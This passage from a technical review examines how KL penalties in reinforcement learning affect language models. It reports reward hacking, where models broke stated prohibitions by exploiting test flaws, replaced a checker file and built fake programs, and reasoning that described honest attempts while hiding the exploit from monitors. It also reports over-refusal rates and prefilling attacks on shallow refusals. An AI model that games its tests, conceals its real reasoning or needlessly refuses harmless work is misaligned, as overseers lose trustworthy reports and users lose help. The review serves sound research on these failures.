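If k and h are equal and the reference gives three kinds of unsafe reply 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the new shares are 52%, 28% and 20%. The replies become more varied but no safer. The KL penalty limits how far they spread but doesn't move them toward refusal.

### Applying the penalty only to harmless prompts

Beacon, the method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose, separates the training prompts into harmful and harmless ones.

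- On a harmful prompt, the reward is a safety score. Training also makes a prewritten safe response more likely, which provides a direction even when every sampled response is unsafe.
- On a harmless prompt, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. A KL penalty with a weight of 1 keeps the policy close to its starting version.

The penalty is meant to prevent over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. XSTest measures this with safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. In an 8B DeepSeek model, ordinary GRPO raised the refusal rate on these questions from 0.4% to 25.6%, while Beacon left it at 0.4%.

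Beacon lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 35.1% to 4.0%. The ablation on the same model measured how much the penalty helped avoid over-refusal.

| Version of Beacon | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.2% |
| Without the KL penalty | 6.6% |
| Without the separate rewards | 7.8% |
| Without either | 14.4% |

These refusal rates are consistent with the penalty's intended purpose, but the ablation's overall safety figures look unreliable. The last row reports an average error of 2.36% over four tests, but the 14.4% refusal rate alone should contribute 3.6 points to that average. The ablation also compares training with and without a penalty on harmless prompts, but doesn't test a penalty on all prompts, so it cannot show how much harm that would have done.

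In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the same division in SaLT-DPO, a method based on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on ranked or scored responses without a separate reward model. They sampled five responses to each harmful prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored the safety of the reasoning and the final answer separately. Training then shifted probability toward the safer responses. On harmless prompts, SaLT-DPO adds a forward penalty, KL(reference‖policy), computed on a set of existing responses.

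In a 7B DeepSeek model, SaLT-DPO lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 59.9% to 1.1%. Compliance with XSTest's safe questions fell from 95.6% to 74.4% with the KL term and to 37.2% without it, so the penalty prevented much of the over-refusal but not all of it. In Qwen3-8B, compliance fell only from 97.4% to 95.6%. Forward KL is a reasonable choice for limiting over-refusal because the reference policy answers harmless questions nearly all the time.

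Restricting the penalty to harmless prompts gives up part of its main attraction, which is that nobody has to list the norms it preserves. Someone must now decide which prompts are harmful, and on those prompts the penalty no longer protects the reference's other habits, such as answering in the user's language. If a harmful prompt is mislabeled as harmless, the penalty keeps the model close to the reference's unsafe response. The opposite mistake removes the protection against needlessly refusing a harmless prompt.

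ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, tries to keep the model close to its starting point through the choice of training data instead of a KL penalty. It instructs a frozen copy of the model to refuse harmful prompts, samples the copy's ordinary responses to harmless ones, and keeps the responses that a safety classifier accepts. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on these responses. For Qwen3-1.7B, an average of the harmful-response and over-refusal rates fell from 35.3% to 17.4%, while average reasoning accuracy fell only from 64.9% to 64.4%.

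### How far into a response a refusal reaches

How well a KL penalty protects a refusal also depends on where in the response the reference policy resists complying. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token and found that, on harmful answers, the two diverged mostly in the first few tokens. Safety training had mainly taught the models to begin with a refusal. An attacker who wrote the first words of a compliant answer, a technique called prefilling, could often get the model to continue.

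Suppose the reference policy begins with a refusal 99% of the time, but continues any compliant opening exactly as a policy that always complies would. The always-compliant policy's KL divergence from the reference is then ln(100), or 4.6 nats, all of it from the opening. Averaged over a 300-token answer, this is only 0.015 nats per token.

Now suppose that the reference also has a 99% chance of returning to a refusal at each of three later points. It then complies to the end with a probability of one in 100 million, and a policy that always does so diverges from it by 18.4 nats. At β = 0.05, the break-even advantage rises from 0.23 to 0.92. The penalty therefore preserves refusals more strongly when the reference has had deeper safety training.

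Qi and colleagues proposed training models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which extends refusal further into the response. They also proposed a constraint for later fine-tuning that keeps the model closer to the original on the first few tokens than on later ones, because shallow refusals are most vulnerable at the start.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so safety training that covers only the answer can leave the reasoning unsafe. Yun and colleagues found that 25.2% of one model's responses to a set of harmful prompts combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. Prefilling attacks succeeded against their 7B starting model 91.7% of the time. Four earlier safety methods lowered that rate to between 33% and 83%, and SaLT-DPO lowered it to 1.7%. Without the part of SaLT-DPO training that scores the reasoning, the rate was 57.0%.

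This is indirect evidence that training on the reasoning as well as the answer makes refusals deeper, because it is based on how often attacks succeed rather than on the divergence at each token. SaLT-DPO also protected Qwen3-8B less against attacks spread over several turns of conversation than against prefilling. It lowered the success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 5.1%, but that of multi-turn attacks only from 60.1% to 50.0%.

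## A stated prohibition under reward pressure

In the refusal tests, training never rewarded a model for breaking the rule. Two 2026 studies from a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute test models on tasks where the prompt states a prohibition and breaking it is almost the only way to earn the reward. The models usually learned to break it whether or not training included a KL penalty. With the penalty, their reasoning often still described an honest attempt.

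### Problems the models could rarely solve

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce an Anthropic experiment with open models. They trained four models on programming-contest problems in an environment with three deliberate flaws, each of which let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. In the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation, they described the flaws and asked the model not to exploit them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for writing its reasoning in the required format, whether or not it had exploited a flaw.

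The researchers kept only problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time, so a model that obeyed the instruction would almost always fail the tests.

Two of the models were Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, taken from the stage just after supervised fine-tuning, so their tendency to follow instructions was an imitated norm. The other two were GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which OpenAI had already post-trained. The training algorithm, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO that normally has no KL penalty, so the researchers added one and trained each model at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

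All four models learned to exploit the flaws at most values of β. One run of the 32B Olmo model learned to do so and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero, and the model then relearned the exploits more robustly. The researchers have no explanation for this. In a wider sweep on the 32B model, with β up to 0.1, runs with a lower β learned to exploit the flaws sooner and more consistently.

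They also tried six versions of the system prompt with the 7B Olmo model at β = 0.02, a KL penalty as strong as InstructGPT's. The versions included one that asked the model to exploit the flaws, one that asked it not to, and one that called exploiting them misaligned. The model learned to exploit the flaws under all six, soonest when the prompt asked it to and latest when the prompt asked it not to.

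### Why the penalty did not hold

The break-even formula predicts this failure on problems that a model never solves honestly. DAPO, like GRPO, divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If the only possible outcomes are passing and failing, this division makes the reward gap between them at least 2. At β = 0.1, a gap of 2 makes an act the more likely choice even if the reference policy does it in only one of 485 million responses. At β = 0.02, one in about 10^43 responses is enough.

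On problems that the model sometimes solves honestly, the optimal policy would keep the reference policy's ratio of honest passes to exploits, since both earn the same reward. Real training can depart from this ratio because every problem updates the same network. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect in a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. They trained it on 64 multiplication problems, with a grader that accepted the right answer to each problem and also one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

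Wrong answers initially made up an average of 12.8% of accepted answers. Under the closed-form optimum, this share would stay the same. It fell to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer and averaged 16.0% when all 64 accepted the same one, although runs in the second case varied widely. Under GRPO with sampled responses, the share for a wrong answer that every problem accepted rose by 66 percentage points. Accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

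The three flaws worked on every contest problem, while an honest program solves only one. If language models behave like the small network, training reinforces an exploit on every problem but each honest solution on only one. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about language models, which they have not tested.

In their experiment, a strong penalty (β = 0.3) returned the share of wrong answers to its starting value. But when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training without a penalty had reduced that share, so adding the penalty undid the improvement and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

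### Reasoning that no longer matched the answer

The team found a second effect while comparing two runs of the 7B Olmo model. The runs had similar rates of exploitation, but in the run with β = 0.02, the chain of thought was much less likely to reveal it. The model reasoned about how to solve the problem and then gave an answer that exploited a flaw. The system prompt also required the model's reasoning to match its output, so these responses broke two stated instructions.

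Golechha and colleagues had only two runs to compare, so they did not claim that the penalty was the cause. In June they published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, in which UK AISI trained the 32B Olmo model with three random seeds, changing only the penalty. Another language model judged whether each response's reasoning matched its answer. In all three pairs of runs, the reasoning matched the answer less often with the penalty (β = 0.02) than without it. Without the penalty, the reasoning usually described the exploit that followed.

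The result was less clear-cut for other models. In a single pair of runs, Qwen-2.5-32B's mismatch rate was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The researchers suggest that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems may have made it write about honest attempts regardless. The GPT-OSS models learned to write two consecutive passages of reasoning, one of which described the exploit.

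One March experiment also suggests that a mismatch can arise without a penalty. The team trained models on invented documents about the flaws, then used the same prohibiting prompt. The 32B Olmo model exploited the flaws without mentioning them in its reasoning. The study reports β = 0 for its other document-trained runs. If this run used the same value, the penalty cannot have caused the mismatch.

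The Olmo result matters more for preserving norms than the exploitation alone. When the reference model obeys the instruction, it writes about solving the problem and then submits a genuine attempt. The reward changed what the model submitted, but the KL penalty helped keep the text that used to accompany genuine attempts. A KL penalty can therefore preserve the language of compliance after the model stops complying. A developer who checked only the reasoning would think the model was trying to follow its instructions.

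### How the penalty could separate the two

UK AISI considers four explanations:

- The starting model has a strong habit of reasoning about honest solutions. This may be part of the explanation for Qwen, but Olmo's reasoning was candid when there was no penalty.
- The model memorizes the three exploits and no longer needs to reason about them. But the unpenalized Olmo runs learned the same exploits and still described them.
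- The model works out the exploit in its internal calculations without writing it down. This is hard to distinguish from memorization.
- The penalty suppresses words that describe the exploit, because the reference seldom writes them. The researchers currently favor this explanation.

In the fourth explanation, the per-token penalty acts as a small reward on the reasoning. If the model can produce the exploit without reasoning about it, describing the exploit adds nothing to the test score. The main pressure on the reasoning is then the penalty, which pushes it toward what the reference policy would have written. At β = 0.02, the penalty contributed only about 2% to 3% of the training loss.

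The closed-form optimum does not by itself predict such a split. Suppose the reference policy's reasoning includes a plan to use an exploit in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and half of those responses carry it out. In 1 of every 10,000 responses, the reasoning describes an honest solution but the response uses an exploit anyway. Exploits stated in the reasoning are then about five times as common as unstated ones. Both kinds earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps that ratio, and most of its exploits are stated in its reasoning.

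A detail of GRPO-style training may explain the difference, although neither study tests this. The loss includes a separate KL penalty for each token, calculated with the preceding text held fixed. Announcing an exploit adds to the penalty immediately. It also makes the exploit more likely under the reference policy, which lowers the penalty on the answer, but the KL term's gradient for the announcement doesn't include that reduction.

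To test the suppression hypothesis, the researchers applied the penalty only to the answer. The mismatch rate fell by roughly half, to about 50%, so pressure on the reasoning seems to explain only part of the effect. Reasoning tokens also diverged much less from the reference in mismatched runs than in candid ones. This is weaker evidence, because reasoning about an honest solution would resemble the reference's usual text whatever had caused it.

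In another run, the researchers kept the full penalty and deducted 0.5 points whenever the judge found a mismatch, while passing the tests was worth 4 points. The reasoning became almost entirely candid, but the model still exploited the flaws. They worry that a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models that learned to repair faulty code also kept taking a shortcut even as they became more open about it. Several training methods made them much more likely to admit the shortcut in their reasoning, but they still passed nearly all the tests they could see while accuracy on hidden tests leveled off at about 32%.

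### Candid reasoning and wider misbehavior

The June study also tested whether models that exploited the flaws behaved badly in other situations, as models do after supervised training on insecure code. Models with candid reasoning had a misalignment rate about three times as high as models whose reasoning concealed the exploit.

This difference seems to depend on how openly the models reasoned about their violations, rather than on the penalty directly limiting how far their behavior changed elsewhere, because the model trained with both the penalty and the deduction for mismatches also had a high misalignment rate. The researchers suggest that a model which repeatedly reasons its way to a violation may absorb the misbehavior more deeply than one that has memorized a trick. If so, developers may have to choose between making violations easier to detect and keeping misbehavior from spreading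 more widely.

The March results only partly support this. The 7B Olmo model had an average misalignment score of 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with β = 0.02, even though its reasoning was less candid with the penalty. The 32B model scored 6.4% without a penalty, with most of that coming from a test in which the model could frame a colleague. Because the rates are this low and there were few runs, a threefold ratio is an uncertain estimate.

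### When rewards conflict

Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a way to predict when training pressure on a chain of thought will make it misleading. As UK AISI describes their framework, it divides the total reward into two parts:

total reward = reward for the output + reward for the chain of thought

The two parts conflict if reasoning that scores well on the second cannot describe the computation needed to score well on the first. The framework predicts that training will then make the reasoning obscure or unfaithful. For example, a reward for reasoning that never mentions an exploit conflicts with passing tests by using that exploit, while a reward for polite reasoning need not conflict with solving equations.

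In the AISI experiments, the only explicit reward for the reasoning was for its format, which did not prevent the model from describing an exploit. UK AISI argues that the KL penalty implicitly supplied the conflicting reward. The reference model rarely writes about using a flaw, so text that does so loses reward. A KL penalty can therefore train the chain of thought even if the developer never scores it. The researchers recommend that companies claiming not to optimize the chain of thought also disclose implicit pressures such as KL penalties.

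The framework also suggests that a small penalty should be harmless if a model can find an exploit only by reasoning about it, because the test reward reinforces that reasoning and should outweigh the penalty. To check how often this might apply, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known exploits and no opportunity to reason in writing. The models were almost always able to produce the exploits, though their safety training would normally discourage them from doing so.

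UK AISI calls its work preliminary and the mechanism a hypothesis. The direct comparison used three seeds for the 32B Olmo model and one for Qwen. The three flaws were easy to use without reasoning because they were simple, worked on every problem and appeared in the prompt. They were partly realistic, since Anthropic had found the same flaws in environments it used to train its own models. But the problems were so hard that honest work could seldom compete with exploiting the flaws, and a more ordinary mix of problems might give a different result.

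### Other tests of reward hacking

A KL penalty made a large difference in an experiment where honest success was more common. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained two Qwen models on school mathematics and used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to score their answers. Without regularization, the models learned to raise their scores with formatting that confused the scoring model. The table gives the percentage of test problems the trained models actually solved.

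| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The 1.5B model solved more than a third of the problems at the start, so it could earn high scores honestly. Under the formula, a deceptive answer then has little or no reward advantage, and a penalty can keep it rare. The 0.5B model rarely succeeded at first, and the penalty helped it much less. Two models are too few to establish this explanation, but it fits the AISI result, where success was also rare. Gradient regularization, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the weights sharply change the reward, worked better than the penalty in both models.

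Very weak penalties have offered little protection. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Every run had a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the training reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. In tests without the loophole, the model's reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. The model had adopted the loophole and lost the honest method. The study had no run without a penalty, so it does not show whether the penalty slowed the decline.

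*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) does make that comparison, for a reward based on a model's confidence in its own answers. Training for confidence eventually degraded the model's performance on code. A penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the rise in confidence and moderately reduced the damage. In the AISI sweep, a stronger penalty also slowed the learning of exploits. By contrast, Liu and colleagues saw no improvement from a penalty when their policies learned to deceive a judge.

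Two other papers attribute the weakness to the penalty applying regardless of the direction of change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that, under idealized training, the penalty limits how far a policy moves from its reference but doesn't determine whether it moves toward correct answers or errors that the grader accepts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested several values of β on a 1-billion-parameter summarization model. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but restricted exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates for which the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher gold reward at a moderate divergence.

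## What the penalty costs in capability

Reinforcement learning makes a model more capable largely by making rare successful responses more common. The KL penalty limits this because it penalizes making rare responses more likely, whether they are useful solution methods or norm violations.

In experiments, the penalty has lowered scores on some tasks where a program checked the answers, and raised them where the reward came from a model that the policy could exploit. Researchers have tried to reduce the drop in scores by relaxing the penalty on selected tokens, replacing the reference during training, or lowering β over time. Each change also alters which conduct the penalty preserves.

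### One price for discoveries and violations

The closed-form optimum depends only on a response's reward and its probability under the reference. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns 0, and a model can solve a problem only with a method it uses once in a million attempts. The calculation is then the same as for a model that can pass its tests only by editing the test file, so a β of about 0.22 keeps both the edit and the solution method below 1 in 10,000 responses.

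| How often the reference succeeds | Optimal success rate, β = 0.22 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.05 the penalty hardly lowers the final success rate, but it also would not prevent a violation that is as rare and as highly rewarded as the discovery. No value of β allows the discovery while preventing such a violation, so a developer who wants that result has to change the reward or start from a reference policy that makes the violation much rarer than the discovery.

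The table shows where ideal training ends, but even a small penalty can slow real training before it gets there. In a choice between two options, the penalty's pull equals β times the change in log-odds since training began. When the odds of choosing a method have risen 22,000-fold, the log-odds have changed by 10. At β = 0.05, the pull is then 0.5, which cancels half of a reward gap of 1.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the reverse KL penalty limits performance by keeping a model from exploring reasoning paths outside the reference's support (the set of responses to which the reference gives any probability). Language models give almost every response some probability, so in practice the penalty discourages paths that are unlikely under the reference but doesn't rule them out. Training without a penalty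 also can't reinforce a method that the model never samples, so a trained model's failure to solve new kinds of problems is weak evidence against the penalty.

The same work proposes a forward KL penalty, combined with a reference reweighted toward high reward. Under a forward penalty, the break-even advantage for a very rare act is only about 2β, however rare the act is. This should make discovery easier, but it also makes rare violations easier.

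### Training with and without a penalty

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on computer terminal tasks such as debugging software and administering a system. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe, but runs with the penalty received less reward overall than runs without it. *TMAX* gives neither the coefficient nor the scores for this comparison, so the size of the reduction in reward is unknown.

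One team removed the KL penalty by setting its coefficient, β, to 0 and stabilized training in other ways. They sampled 32 responses per task, used higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, and replaced GRPO with a variant called DPPO. Over 500 steps, their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 41.9% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, and from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software.

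DPPO comes from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which stresses that low-probability tokens matter for exploration. DPPO leaves a token out of an update if the token's probability has changed too much since the model generated it. Ivison and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 in absolute probability. A token that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has moved by only 0.001, although its log-ratio is 6.9. The method therefore stabilizes training but still lets rare tokens become common, including those that begin a forbidden act.

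A light check of the trained 9B model found cheating that the starting model had not done. In two attempts at one task, the model replaced a file that the checker relied on with a filter that did nothing. In two attempts at each of two other tasks, it built fake programs that printed the expected output. In its reasoning, the model described the fakes as simplifications of a task that had become too complicated. All these attempts scored zero. The researchers did not check a penalized model, so the result doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the cheating.

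*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports scores for both kinds of reward. On GSM8K, a program rewarded correct answers in the required format, and the scores below are accuracies. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a learned model provided the reward, and the scores show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

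| Task and size of Qwen2.5 model | Before RL | RL without a penalty | RL with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and the larger model's by almost nothing. This fits the formula, since a model that starts by solving 3% of problems must diverge by at least ln(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats, to solve a typical problem every time, while a model that starts at 37.5% needs only about 1 nat. The penalty improved every result with the reward model, and also when a language model judged the GSM8K answers. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength for each AlpacaFarm model, so those figures show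 its effect at the best strength they found.

A penalty can also help when a program checks the answers. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without a penalty, and that even β = 0.0001 fixed the problem. The researchers suggest that this may be specific to visual-spatial reasoning. A penalty this weak can't do much to protect a norm, but it may still prevent collapse because a policy that produces nonsense can be thousands of nats from its reference over a long response, which makes the penalty noticeable even with a tiny β.

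A robotics experiment found a similarly narrow useful range. In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained simulated drones to play volleyball and penalized departures from their earlier flying skills. With no penalty, the drones won hardly any games against the earlier version. With a coefficient of 0.0001 they won more than half, and with 0.01 their performance quickly collapsed. The researchers think that game results alone gave the flying skills too little feedback, while the strong penalty made the drones repeat old movements without adapting. Both extremes can therefore fail, but these results are little help in choosing β for a language model.

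### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

If only a few tokens in a response have to change, a developer could relax the penalty on those tokens and keep it elsewhere. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tested this idea on arithmetic. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters from scratch to add numbers of up to a certain length, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits correctly added 98.9% of seven-digit pairs but only 48.8% of eight-digit pairs.

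Many failures came from the same few points in the calculation. When the model copied a long number into its next step, it tended to drop a digit, as though the number had a familiar length, and it never recovered. Vassoyan and colleagues call these points critical tokens, because a mistake there ruins the answer. The pretrained model was also less certain at critical tokens than at other tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.13 for the seven-digit model and 0.33 for a three-digit model.

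Their modified penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by

certainty^k, where certainty = 1 − (entropy of the reference's next-token distribution)/(maximum possible entropy)

With k = 150, a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.87 keeps less than a billionth. The probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens often fell back to its initial level under the standard penalty, but rose and stayed high under the modified one. With the modified penalty, the model also became clearly more accurate on eight-digit numbers.

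A larger test with nine random seeds found a smaller benefit. Values of k from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, with wide margins of error. Training became less stable at k = 1,000 and much worse at k = 10,000, where even a token with certainty 0.999 keeps less than 0.01% of its penalty. This suggests the penalty on confident tokens was useful.

The title of Vassoyan and colleagues' paper overstates its evidence. They report no run without a penalty, so they do not show how much the standard penalty reduced capability. They also used a coefficient of 5 with a reward of at most 1. Coefficients in different loss functions are only roughly comparable, but this is far above the 0.02 to 0.05 common in RLHF, and a weaker standard penalty might have interfered less.

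The modified penalty should protect strict rules better than loose habits. For example, suppose a reference chooses between refusing and complying at the first token, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 150. That token keeps about 99% of its penalty if the reference refuses 99.99% of the time, 46% if it refuses 99% of the time, and about 0.005% if it is evenly split.

In an unfamiliar situation, however, the reference may be uncertain because it has seen few people act in similar circumstances. The modified penalty of Vassoyan and colleagues then leaves the policy free to follow the reward, whereas the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues asks for help when its hypotheses disagree. The modified penalty also does not loosen when the reference is confidently wrong about the new task, as in the algebra experiment where a KL term blocked nearly all learning of swapped operators.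 Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address overconfidence.

### Replacing the reference during training

A reference reset replaces the frozen model with a recent copy of the policy. The divergence drops to zero, so the policy can move away again without being penalized for its earlier changes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that ProRL, a method for prolonged reasoning RL, uses resets because the penalty on accumulated divergence outweighs the reward after a few hundred steps with a fixed reference.

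In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), validation scores on programming-contest problems fell sharply when the researchers extended one training run. In other cases, scores leveled off while the KL divergence spiked. To restore stability, the researchers replaced the reference policy and cleared the optimizer's stored statistics. Because they made both changes together, their results don't isolate the effect of the new reference.

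The gradient-regularization study gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained four models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the final judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's summary to a human one.

| Model | After SFT | RL with a fixed reference | RL with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
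| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. In a sweep on the 1B Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets, and lowering β gradually also fell short. After each reset, reward rises quickly and then levels off. The researchers think resets help because training past that point lets the policy settle into a region where small changes to its weights matter less and the reward model is more accurate. This explanation concerns a learned reward model, so it does not rule out the survey's explanation for tasks where a program checks the answers.

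The advantage did not carry over to AlpacaFarm. There, resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for the three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference. Resets also need many more training steps.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) models the ideal case, in which each round uses the previous round's optimal policy as its reference and keeps β fixed. In closed form, the first round multiplies the original reference by exp(reward/β). The second multiplies the result by exp(reward/β) again, which gives reference × exp(2 × reward/β). After i rounds, the optimum is the one a single round would reach with a weaker penalty of β/i toward the original model, which matters for preserving norms.

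Suppose the imitated model breaks a rule once in a million responses, breaking it increases the reward by 0.5, and β is 0.1. Each round then multiplies the odds of a violation by e⁵, or about 148.

| Round | Violations by the reference | Violations by the trained policy | KL from the current reference | KL from the imitated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.0006 nats |
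| 2 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 0.09 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 3 | 2.2% | 77% | 2.4 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 4 | 77% | 99.8% | 0.25 nats | 13.8 nats |

If the original reference were kept, violations would stay at 0.015% however long training continued. With resets, the second round's reference already breaks the rule at 148 times the original rate. By the fourth round, the reference breaks it in most responses, so the penalty works against a return to obeying it. If the developer then corrected the reward so that violations earned nothing extra, a fifth round would still end with a violation rate of 99.8%, because the penalty would keep the policy close to a reference that almost always breaks the rule.

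A developer who measures divergence only from the current reference gets little warning that the policy has moved away from the original model, which learned from people. In the fourth round, the measured divergence falls to 0.25 nats, but the policy is 13.8 nats from the original model. The developer can detect this by keeping the original model and continuing to measure the distance to it.

Norms that do not affect the reward are better preserved, because equally rewarded replies keep their original ratio through any number of ideal rounds. Real training is less exact, so a round might accidentally lower the share of French answers to French questions from 90% to 85%. The next round then uses 85% as its reference, and nothing in the objective restores the share to 90%.

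### Lowering the penalty over time

A decaying schedule starts with a strong penalty and weakens it, while the reference stays the same. The most detailed test of this approach comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied how a model picks up a teacher's habits from training text that seems unrelated to those habits. They told a teacher model to favor an animal, had it write solutions to GSM8K problems, and removed any solution that mentioned the animal or gave a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the remaining solutions.

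In one experiment, researchers added a forward KL term toward the original model with a weight of 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then lowered the weight steadily to zero. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal as a favorite by 3.3 percentage points. With the KL penalty, the rise was 0.9 points. GSM8K accuracy improved by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. The difference varied by model, and the 8B Llama model gained 7.3 points less with the penalty.

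The schedule also helped preserve an imitated norm. When the researchers trained a model on solutions in French, it learned much of the mathematics but still answered English questions in English.

On three of the models, the researchers compared penalty schedules with the same maximum weight. Concentrating the penalty early in training gave a better balance between accuracy and the unwanted trait than a constant penalty did, and applying it late gave a worse one. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers averaged the trait's probability over checkpoints throughout training. A penalty that delays the trait lowers that average even if the trait appears near the end, while a late penalty has no effect on the checkpoints before it begins.

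Whether a fading penalty would work in reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a small amount of further training without a penalty brought broad misalignment back, and any schedule that ends at zero includes such a period. If breaking a rule earns reward, the closed-form optimum at the end of training depends on the final β, however strong the penalty was earlier. An early penalty could still help if it steers the policy toward an honest method that earns the same reward, because switching methods later would then add little reward.

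### Loss of variety

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty or reward maximization makes trained models give less varied responses. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* attributes this to the reverse KL penalty, arguing that it confines the policy to paths the reference already takes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to maximizing average reward instead.

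The two claims concern different kinds of variety. Suppose a reference solves a problem by three methods, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of its correct solutions, and all correct solutions earn the same reward. The penalized optimum keeps these shares at every β. A fourth method that the reference almost never uses would stay just as rare relative to the others, even if equally correct. The penalty therefore helps preserve existing methods but also hinders the growth of new ones.

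At the values of β common in reasoning RL, the penalty only weakly discourages a policy from losing methods. A policy that always uses the first of the three methods, which makes up 70% of the reference's correct solutions, diverges from the reference's mix of correct solutions by ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. At β = 0.001, that lowers the objective by less than 0.0004. Sampling noise could easily outweigh such a small penalty, and the policy might settle on one method even though the optimum includes all three. The loss of variety would then be due to noise that the penalty was too weak to counteract, not to the penalty itself.

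Exploration can also slow without a change in β. When Vassoyan and colleagues applied the same penalty coefficient to models pretrained on numbers of different lengths, the models that had seen longer numbers started out more accurate but tended to level off. The researchers suggest that these models explored less because they made fewer early mistakes. The remaining mistakes were also less uniform, and correcting them may take much longer training.

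## Published training recipes that keep, weaken or drop the penalty

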